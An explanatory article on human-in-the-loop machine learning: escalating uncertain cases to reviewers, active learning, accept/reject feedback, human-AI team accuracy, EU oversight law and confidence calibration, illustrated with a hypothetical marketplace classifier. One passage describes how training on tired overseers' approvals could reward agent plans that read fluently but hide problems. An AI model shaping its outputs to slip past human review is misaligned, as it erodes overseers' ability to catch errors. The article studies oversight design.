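# Human-in-the-loop design patterns for machine learning: escalating uncertain cases, choosing what to label, and learning from accept/reject feedback

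## What people do in a machine learning system

A human-in-the-loop system is a machine learning system in which a person's judgement is a planned step in training or using the model. For example, a doctor may mark tumours on scans to train a model, a moderator may decide what to do with forum posts when a model's output is uncertain, and a programmer may be asked for permission before a coding assistant deletes a file. More training does not remove all of a model's mistakes, and people are too slow and expensive to check everything it produces. Most of the design work is therefore deciding where to use limited human attention.

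### A marketplace and its classifier

In a hypothetical online marketplace, sellers post 10,000 new listings a day, and the company wants to keep out those that break its rules, such as counterfeit handbags or prescription drugs. A classifier, which is a model that sorts things into classes, marks each listing as allowed or prohibited. The company also employs reviewers, who either decide a listing themselves or check the model's decision on it. Each review costs $0.50, and each wrong decision costs $5. The reviewers can handle at most 1,200 listings a day, so the model decides most listings alone. Chow's rule is a formula that turns costs like these into a threshold, the confidence score below which the system hands a case to a person.

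The company builds the classifier from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. It gathers old listings and labels each with the right answer, "allowed" or "prohibited". During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model's answers on these examples mostly match the labels. The trained model then classifies new listings, a step called inference. Its parameters do not change during inference, so it does not learn from the listings it sorts. To change the model, the company must retrain it by running the training procedure again with newer or better labels.

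Labels usually come from people, who make mistakes. A label can therefore differ from the ground truth, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the thing that actually happened. For example, someone judging a handbag from four photographs might label a fake as genuine.

A classifier usually returns a predicted probability for each listing, not just a class. The probability is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.97 for "prohibited", and ordinary software around the model turns it into an action, for instance by blocking everything above 0.5. By the model's estimate, listings at 0.97 and 0.03 are both clear cases, while a listing at 0.52 is close to a coin toss. Designers use this difference to build a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the model's output is to be right. The score should be taken at face value only if it is calibrated, meaning that scores agree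 with results.

A false positive is a harmless listing that the model blocks, and a false negative is a prohibited one that it lets through. Google's *AI Outside In* uses "false alarm" and "missed target" instead, because almost everyone, including professionals, finds the standard names confusing. "Positive" means the class the model is looking for, not a good result, so in the marketplace a positive is a counterfeit. The example assigns a cost of $5 to either mistake. Costs are seldom this simple for real companies, since a blocked seller complains at once but a buyer may take weeks to notice a fake.

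A model's error rate can also change over time. Its error rate on old listings predicts its future error rate only if new listings resemble the old ones, and in practice they stop doing so as sellers of fakes adopt new code words, new gadgets go on sale, and laws change. Google notes that independent draws from an unchanging distribution are "almost never exactly found in the real world". A change between a model's training data and the data it now receives is called distribution shift. The model keeps returning normal-looking probabilities when this happens.

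Some systems produce text or actions instead of classes. A language model estimates how likely a token (a word or a piece of one) is to occur in a longer run of text, and a large one can write answers, summaries and code by producing one token after another. Such output is harder to check than a class because long text or code often has no single correct answer to compare it with, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, doing things on the web or handing work to other agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an agent as doing this "with little to no human oversight", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*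 (2026) has the same phrase. On that definition, a person is part of an agent's loop only if someone designs a role for them.

### Where a person can act

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. People's roles are part of the system. Two marketplaces could run the same classifier and still differ completely in which people look at which items.

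Before training, people supply labels. They can label a random sample of old listings, or an algorithm can choose which unlabelled listings they see next. The second method is active labelling, which most of the literature calls active learning. It helps mainly where labels are scarce or expensive.

During use, the system can hand a case to a person to decide instead of acting on the model's output, which is called escalation. It can also choose an action itself and ask a person to allow or refuse it, as many agents do by showing their user an approval prompt. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) breaks the design of such a step into four questions: what triggers it, who receives the request, what kind of answer the person gives, and through which channel the request travels. It argues for asking only on defined triggers, because constant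 involvement would cancel the time that automation saves.

Machine learning systems differ in how much they depend on a person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where the system produces no decision until the person contributes, from a switch, where the system runs by default and the person can step in to stop it or change the result. They illustrate this with a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the levels are adjacent, a reviewer's absence stops the system only at level 5.

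Baum and Laux would reserve "human in the loop" for gates and use "human on the loop" for switches. They concede that which term applies depends on what counts as the process. In the marketplace, the reviewer is a gate for a single escalated listing, but the site as a whole would keep publishing other listings without a reviewer. The wider sense of "human in the loop" is more useful to someone building a system, because the same few people tend to do several of these jobs. Having a gate also doesn't guarantee careful review, since a reviewer who approves everything is still a gate.

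When a user accepts, edits, refuses or rates an output, the system can store that reaction as an accept/reject signal. The company can also draw an audit sample, a random selection from the cases that no person reviewed, and have people check it. (In governance documents, an audit is usually a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets some standard, which is how Bengio and colleagues use the word.) Checking afterwards has a limit, which Baum and Laux describe in terms of when a decision takes effect. A weekly review of logs can change how the system behaves next week, but not the decisions already made. If the marketplace held every listing back until an end-of-day check, the delay would not matter, because the reviewer could still stop the bad ones.

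### A catalogue of ten patterns

*Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) catalogues the recurring designs, as software engineers do for other problems. *IEEE Software* published it in summer 2024 as *Design Patterns for Machine Learning-Based Systems With Humans in the Loop*. Four patterns cover training, four cover operation, and two cover collaboration between people and the model. The two collaboration patterns can be combined with any of the others.

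| Pattern | Stage | What people do | Where it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Training | Label examples that an algorithm picks | Plenty of unlabelled data, few labels | Tedious at scale; needs fast retraining between rounds |
| Visual interactive learning | Training | Explore a plot of the data and pick what to label | Labellers who know the subject | Needs a visual interface; plots clutter as data grow |
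| Trick the model | Training | Invent inputs that make the model fail | A testing phase after training | Extra computing; retraining can have side effects |
| Prompt-based learning | Training | Write instructions for a large pre-trained model | Hardly any data for the task | Many rewrites; misleading output |
| Recommendation system | Operation | Make every decision, with the model's suggestion in view | Hard, high-stakes decisions, as in medicine | Does not scale; people may trust false evidence |
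| Active moderation | Operation | Decide the cases on which the model is uncertain | Accuracy needs beyond what the model can reach | Misses some errors; near-perfection takes much manual work |
| Thumbs up or down | Operation | Confirm or correct outputs while using them | Early deployment; users who look at single predictions | Correcting distracts from the real task |
| Continuous learning | Operation | Keep labelling new data for regular retraining | Data that change | Frequent retraining is costly |
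| Instance-based explanation | Collaboration | Read the reasons or uncertainty behind an output | Users who need grounds for trust | Can make a wrong output convincing |
| Crowd agreement | Collaboration | Judge the same case independently of one another | Labels that vary between people | Conflicts need a rule for settling them |

Active labelling is usually called active learning. In the procedure Andersen and Maalej describe, the algorithm ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the model is expected to learn from each, a person labels the top few, and the model retrains on the enlarged set. The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

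The catalogue lists escalation as active moderation. As training data grow, a model's accuracy levels off, sometimes below what the job requires, and more labels no longer help. The system therefore estimates how reliable each prediction is, usually from the model's uncertainty, and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Reviewers never see confident mistakes, such as a counterfeit that the marketplace's model scores as clearly allowed.

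Accept/reject feedback roughly corresponds to the pattern Andersen and Maalej call thumbs up or down. They describe it mostly as a button for overwriting or relabelling an output that the user finds wrong, though the name suggests a rating. Their examples include Google Translate. Using those corrections to improve the model requires a separate pattern, continuous learning, which adds labelled examples from everyday use to the training data. Without it, users can still correct outputs, but the recorded corrections go unused.

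The recommendation pattern fits poorly with the others because the expert decides every case and the model only advises. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue that such systems should be called "AI-in-the-loop" because the human is in control. They are concerned more with evaluation than with the name, because the model's accuracy alone is the wrong measure when the expert makes the decisions.

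Andersen and Maalej built their catalogue of ten patterns from one search and their own experience of building human-in-the-loop systems. They searched Google and Google Scholar for "human-in-the-loop" combined with "machine learning", "classification" or "regression", and looked through the first 100 results for reusable solutions that involve users or domain experts, excluding those meant for data scientists and engineers. They call the list likely incomplete and leave it to later work to evaluate how useful it is in practice. The catalogue is therefore a good shared vocabulary but weak evidence that any given pattern works. It also lacks patterns for asking people to approve an agent's actions and for having them check a random sample of the cases that the model decided alone.

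### Correcting this output and improving the next model

Andersen and Maalej define a pattern as anything that uses human feedback to address "the learning behavior or prediction outcome" of a system. Addressing how a system learns is a quite different purpose from addressing what it predicts.

When a reviewer blocks an escalated listing, they correct one output but don't change the model. If a copy of the listing arrives an hour later, the model will return the same score and somebody will have to decide again, unless the company has other software for catching copies. Labelling old listings has no effect on the site until the company retrains the model with the new labels.

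People who write about humans in the loop often mean only one of these roles. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning*, describe the aim as "to train an accurate prediction model with minimum cost". Bengio and colleagues define the term as people keeping decision-making authority by approving actions before they happen, and do not mention learning. Mitchell and colleagues trace the confusion to separate histories that have since merged: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the human's input trains the model.

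The confusion does harm when a company cites people who help a model learn as proof that people oversee its decisions. Suppose the marketplace announces that "people are in the loop", but those people only label old listings. They do not help a seller whose listing the model wrongly blocks today. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight", and suggests asking whether a human in the loop is there for learning or decision-making. If it is decision-making, the paper suggests also asking what effect the person has and where the evidence for it is. That seems the right test, and a buyer or regulator could apply it with little effort.

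Part of the trouble is that a single click can serve both correction and learning. The reviewer's verdict on an escalated listing settles that listing, and the company can also keep it as a label for retraining. But correction and learning often call for different cases. If a thousand nearly identical doubtful listings arrive in one afternoon, each needs a decision, but the model will learn little from the last nine hundred. Success in correction is measured by the errors that remain after review, and success in learning by the next model's accuracy on listings it has not seen.

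Reusing people's approvals as training data can also make those approvals less informative. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired overseer who approves an agent's plan because the explanation reads fluently. If developers count that approval as a success and train on it, they reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes problems even harder for the next overseer to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it, but it could arise without bad intent if people approve plans they have not actually examined.

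The marketplace must use the same 1,200 reviews a day for both purposes. When the reviewers are fully booked, reviewing an old listing to help the model learn means letting the model decide one of that day's doubtful listings alone.

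## Deciding whether a person will improve the result

The marketplace should pay for reviews only if its reviewers make better decisions than the classifier on the listings they receive, which they may not do. A designer can check this with a small trial and some arithmetic before building a review queue.

### The team accuracy formula

Suppose the model decides the cases on which it is confident and a reviewer decides the rest. Let *c* be the coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides without a person. Let *k* be the model's accuracy on those cases, and *r* the reviewer's accuracy on the cases sent over. Then:

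team accuracy = (*c* × *k*) + ((1 − *c*) × *r*)

If a model is confident on 80% of cases and right on 97.5% of those, but right on only 60% of the remaining hard cases, its overall accuracy is 90% (0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.60). Reviewer A would be right on 85% of all cases and 80% of the hard ones. Having Reviewer A decide the hard cases would raise overall accuracy to 94%. Reviewer B would be right on only 55% of the hard cases, so having Reviewer B decide them would give 89%, which is lower than the model's accuracy alone.

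| Who decides | Confident cases (80% of all) | Hard cases (20% of all) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Reviewer A alone | 86.25% | 80% | 85% |
| Model, with Reviewer A on hard cases | 97.5% | 80% | 94% |
| Model, with Reviewer B on hard cases | 97.5% | 55% | 89% |

The model decides the confident cases with or without a reviewer, so they don't affect the comparison. If *s* is the model's accuracy on the cases it would escalate, escalation changes the team's accuracy by (1 − *c*) × (*r* − *s*). Accuracy rises by four points with Reviewer A and falls by one point with Reviewer B.

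A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether they will improve the result. Reviewer A is less accurate than the model overall and still helps. Someone who got every easy case right and 55% of the hard ones would be 91% accurate overall, better than the model, but would lower the team's accuracy by a percentage point. With a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the team's accuracy could be anywhere from 83%, if all the reviewer's mistakes fall on the model's hard cases, to 98%, if they all fall on easy cases that the reviewer will never see.

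Reviews also have to save at least as much as they cost. If a review costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $5, the marketplace's reviewers break even when they are right 10 percentage points more often than the classifier on the listings they receive. Reviewer A's 20-point lead saves an average of $1 in mistakes per review.

In the formula, *r* should be the reviewer's accuracy under working conditions. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may follow it (automation bias), which moves *r* towards *s* and reduces the gain.

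### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person and a model together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, with a separate number for the team's performance. Complementarity is less common than one might expect.

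*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

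On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the outcomes measured, the average experiment would have got better results by using whichever of the two was stronger alone. A company that compares assisted staff only with unassisted staff could see an improvement even when the AI alone would have done better.

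The loss was in decision tasks (−0.27), where people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when checking listings. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Relative skill made a larger difference. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. In one of the experiments, the same pool of participants used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were 81% accurate on their own and 90% accurate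 with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence against assuming that a person with an AI adviser will outperform the AI alone, but it provides hardly any evidence about escalation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so a weak reviewer could override any of the AI's good answers. Under escalation, the model's confident answers stand, and a weak reviewer can do harm only in the escalated cases. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps or hurts.

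The averages also hide large differences between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in the comparison with the better party to something other than sampling error. Results may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted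 the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The earlier pattern seems to hold for newer systems, but no independent team has confirmed it yet.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better against both yardsticks when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. Escalation divides work by case instead of by sub-task, so the finding supports it only indirectly. Crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other participants did, so their results may understate what trained reviewers can do.

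The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and AI models diagnosed more accurately than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. The study covered over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written case descriptions.

Forecasting looks less promising. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions under which combining human and model predictions improves on both. The gain depends on how their errors are correlated as well as on their accuracy. On a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet these conditions without prompting, and prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect. Whether the errors differ enough seems to depend on the task, so a designer has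 to measure it.

### What to measure first

A trial can start with 200 cases drawn at random from those the system would escalate. The company establishes the right answers by a slower, more reliable method. For instance, the marketplace might buy the doubtful handbags and have an expert examine them. Reviewers then decide the same cases with the time and tools they would have on the job, but without seeing the model's answers. If the finished system will show reviewers the model's answers, a further round of the trial should show them too.

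Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 100 | 60 |
| **Reviewer wrong** | 20 | 20 |

The reviewer is right on 160 cases (80%) and the model on 120 (60%). Handing these cases to the reviewer corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 20, for a net gain of 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. A trial of this size can therefore detect a lead like Reviewer A's, but it cannot reliably detect one of five points.

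The table also shows how often the model and the reviewer err on different cases. If they were wrong on exactly the same cases, review would cost money without improving the results. Here both were wrong on 20 cases, so no method of choosing between their answers could exceed 90% accuracy on this sample. Only the model was right on another 20, so sending every case to the reviewer would replace those correct answers with wrong ones. With enough records like these, a company can train a rule to predict which cases a person will handle better, an approach called learning to defer.

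People and models often make the same errors because they rely on the same information. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated when they draw on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. The marketplace has a similar problem if it trained its classifier on its reviewers' past decisions, because the classifier learned to label as genuine any kind of counterfeit that the reviewers always missed.

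Whether a reviewer improves the result depends partly on whether they have information the model lacks. A reviewer who can ask the seller for a receipt has an advantage over the classifier, while one who sees only the same four photographs may just be guessing with more confidence. The trial can test this by giving reviewers the extra information for a random half of the cases. If the improvement comes from something already in the company's database, such as the age of the seller's account, it may be cheaper to give the model that data. There is a better reason to employ a person when someone has to go and get the information.

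Designers often expect people to do better than a model on unfamiliar inputs, but that also needs testing. *Confirmation bias* reports that Liu and colleagues (2021) gave human-AI teams examples unlike the model's training data in three challenging tasks, and the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

Average accuracy can be the wrong measure if some mistakes are far worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues cite radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. A person who prevents such errors may be worth having even if the model is more accurate on average. A random sample of 200 cases may not include any that lead to these errors, so the trial should deliberately add some and report their results separately.

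### When the law requires a person

The law requires human oversight of some systems even if a trial favours the model. In the European Union, the most important provisions are Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

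None of this requires a person to decide every case. Article 14 mostly requires what Baum and Laux call a "switch", but it requires a "gate" for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

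*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but the reviewers' employer decides how many cases they must clear in an hour.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates after technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance ran late. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

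Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Blocking one handbag listing probably has no such effect on a seller, but closing the account of someone who lives off their sales might.

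The European Commission has proposed amendments to Article 22 that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. An early compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and the existing Article 22 applies until they produce a new law.

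### Whether oversight rules protect people

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Such rules give false reassurance. An agency can justify a flawed or contentious system by pointing to the official who checks it, and when the system does harm, that official takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

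Green also sees a loophole in the word "solely" in Article 22, since an organisation might escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Workload remains a problem whatever the rule's wording. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green's point that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

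Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides accuracy, which would still matter even if a model made fewer mistakes than an official. Green's own paper sets out several of their reasons, drawing on the legal scholar Danielle Citron's work on due process and the computer scientist Reuben Binns's work on individual justice. Individual justice means considering a person's own circumstances, whereas a model judges them by patterns among other people. A person who loses a benefit or a livelihood is also owed an explanation and a hearing from somebody with the authority to reverse the decision.

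These are good reasons for human review, but only if the reviewer has time, information and authority. Someone who clears a case every 20 seconds and never overrules the model doesn't make decisions more accurate or give the people affected a hearing. This is why Green is persuasive in arguing that an agency should have to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts a system.

Human reviewers are often more useful on appeals than in routine review. A seller who appeals can supply a receipt the classifier never saw, and there are far fewer appeals than listings. If routine review lowers accuracy and the law leaves the choice open, the marketplace could let the classifier decide and put its reviewers on appeals. Where the law requires oversight during operation, the company cannot drop the reviewers after a bad trial. It has to either give them more time or better information and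 test again, or not use the system.

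## Getting a confidence score that picks out errors

Escalation works only if the model's mistakes tend to get low confidence scores, since reviewers never see its confident mistakes.

### Six sources of a score

| Score | How to compute it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | max *p* | Class probabilities |
| Gap between the top two classes | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | Class probabilities |
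| Entropy | −Σ *p* log₂ *p* | Class probabilities |
| Disagreement | Compare the answers of several models, or of one model asked several times | Several times the computing |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | A language model |
| Error predictor | Train a second model to predict whether the first is right | Past cases with known answers, including many errors |

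Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have 0.5 each, so high entropy means low confidence. With only two classes, entropy, the gap and the highest probability all put cases in the same order, and the marketplace gains nothing by switching between them. They can differ once there are three classes, for example if the marketplace adds "needs a licence":

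| Class probabilities | Highest | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The listing in the top row is more doubtful by the gap, but the other one is more doubtful by entropy. The highest probability is a sensible default. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a large 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues found it often hard to beat.

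A company can measure disagreement between classifiers by training perhaps five copies from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. With a language model, it can ask the same question ten times with some randomness in the output. If seven answers match, the score is 0.7. Free-text answers may say the same thing in different words, so a method called semantic entropy groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

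The model usually states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Alternatively, the system can ask the model whether its answer is correct and compute P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the token probabilities. An error predictor can take any of these scores as inputs.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose the marketplace tests its classifier on 1,000 listings with known answers, and the classifier gets 958 right. It gives 200 of the listings a score of 0.9 and gets 160 of them right, so its accuracy on those is 0.8, which is 0.1 below the score. It gives the other 800 a score of 0.9975 and gets 798 right, which matches the score exactly.

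Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − average score|

The calibration error here is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.02. Giving every listing a score of 0.958, the classifier's accuracy, would reduce the error to zero, but the score would be useless for escalation because every listing would tie. At 10,000 listings a day, the classifier makes 420 mistakes. Sending 1,200 listings to reviewers at random would catch about 50 of them. Sending the 1,200 lowest-scoring listings would catch all 420 if the score ranked every mistake below every correct decision.

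The imperfectly calibrated scores are much more useful, because 40 of the 42 errors in the test are among the 200 lower-scored listings. The ranking of the scores determines which cases reach a person. Calibration matters when the company uses the score as a probability, for example to set a threshold from costs.

AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The test scores have an AUROC of 0.89, and the constant score has 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it reflects both calibration and ranking. Lower is better. The test scores have a Brier score of 0.036, and the constant score has 0.040.

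### Two plots that test a score

A reliability diagram shows how well a model's scores are calibrated. The company groups labelled cases by score, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and plots each group's accuracy against its average score. Scores are calibrated where the points fall on the diagonal and overconfident where they fall below it. The model must not have trained on these cases.

The curve of selective risk against coverage shows ranking. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, describe it as a standard way to compare systems that may decline to answer. To draw it, the company sorts the cases from highest score to lowest, moves the threshold down the list, and plots the error rate among the cases above the threshold at each step. For the 1,000 test listings:

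| Coverage | Risk with the test scores | Risk with a constant score | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The 2.4% is an average because the system chooses at random among the 200 listings tied at 0.9. Perfect ranking gives the best curve possible without changing the classifier's answers. Rabanser and Papernot judge a confidence score by how far its curve is from this ideal, which separates the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the classifier.

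### What recalibration can fix

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to recalibrate a classifier. A classifier first computes a raw number *z* for each class and then converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw number by the same constant *T* before the conversion:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) ÷ Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ / *T*)

If the raw numbers for two classes are 4 and 1, the higher probability is 0.95 at *T* = 1 and 0.82 at *T* = 2. The company picks the *T* whose probabilities best fit a set of labelled cases.

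With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases. Rescoring the marketplace's 200 listings from 0.9 to 0.8 would bring the calibration error to zero, but those listings would still be at the bottom, so the risk-coverage curve would not move. With more classes, temperature scaling can swap some cases, but the effect is usually small. In tests on small pictures in 100 classes, Rabanser (2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*) used it to reduce a small network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008, but the area between the network's curve and the ideal one only fell from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging five networks reduced that area to 0.065.

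Some recalibration methods can make escalation worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it because it destroys the order within each range.

### Scores from language models

You can ask a language model how confident it is through any interface, but the answers tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

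Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a one-year margin, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a 20-year margin, they were underconfident, at 80.5% against 92.0%. Because confidence changed much less than the true probability between hard and easy questions, it is a weak guide to which questions need human review.

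Stated confidence also clusters at a few values, so many answers get the same score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and the entropy of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does.

Training can reduce the overconfidence without improving the ranking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded a small reasoning model for well-calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. This kind of training adjusts only the confidence values that the model produces, and before training, fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 0.5.

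Their remedy is to train the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. This improved both calibration and ranking when combined with five existing training methods. However, a company can use it only on a model it can retrain.

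Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the answer's probability a less informative confidence score. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model gives it, so the answer's tokens become very likely whether or not the answer is right. Agreement among ten separate answers to the same question remained a reliable score, and reasoning often made it more reliable.

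*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of one model on questions about whether an object was in a picture. The entropy of the answer separated false "yes" answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.899 in the ordinary version but 0.492, about chance, in the reasoning version. A reasoning model from another family kept an AUROC of 0.716, so the loss depends on the model's training. Each figure rests on at most 51 false "yes" answers, so the exact values are uncertain.

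In both reasoning models, the entropy of the reasoning text was a better confidence score than the entropy of the answer. Singal also withheld the reasoning version's unclear answers and those with the longest reasoning, which raised accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8% at 62.7% coverage. The ordinary version reached 96.7% at about the same coverage using answer entropy alone, so the reasoning version was the worse choice on this task.

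The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated. In the lifespan task, Michael and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for other models. But that compares different models, and giving the same model more reasoning can make its calibration worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that moving from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Anthropic's Claude. A company should test a score on the model and reasoning setting it will use, and test it again when either changes.

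### An error predictor for content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combined several scores to decide which content moderation decisions to escalate, a task much like the marketplace's. The language model answers each question with one digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for "inconclusive evidence" and 3 for "inconclusive definition". Each digit is one token, so the system can read the probability of each answer directly.

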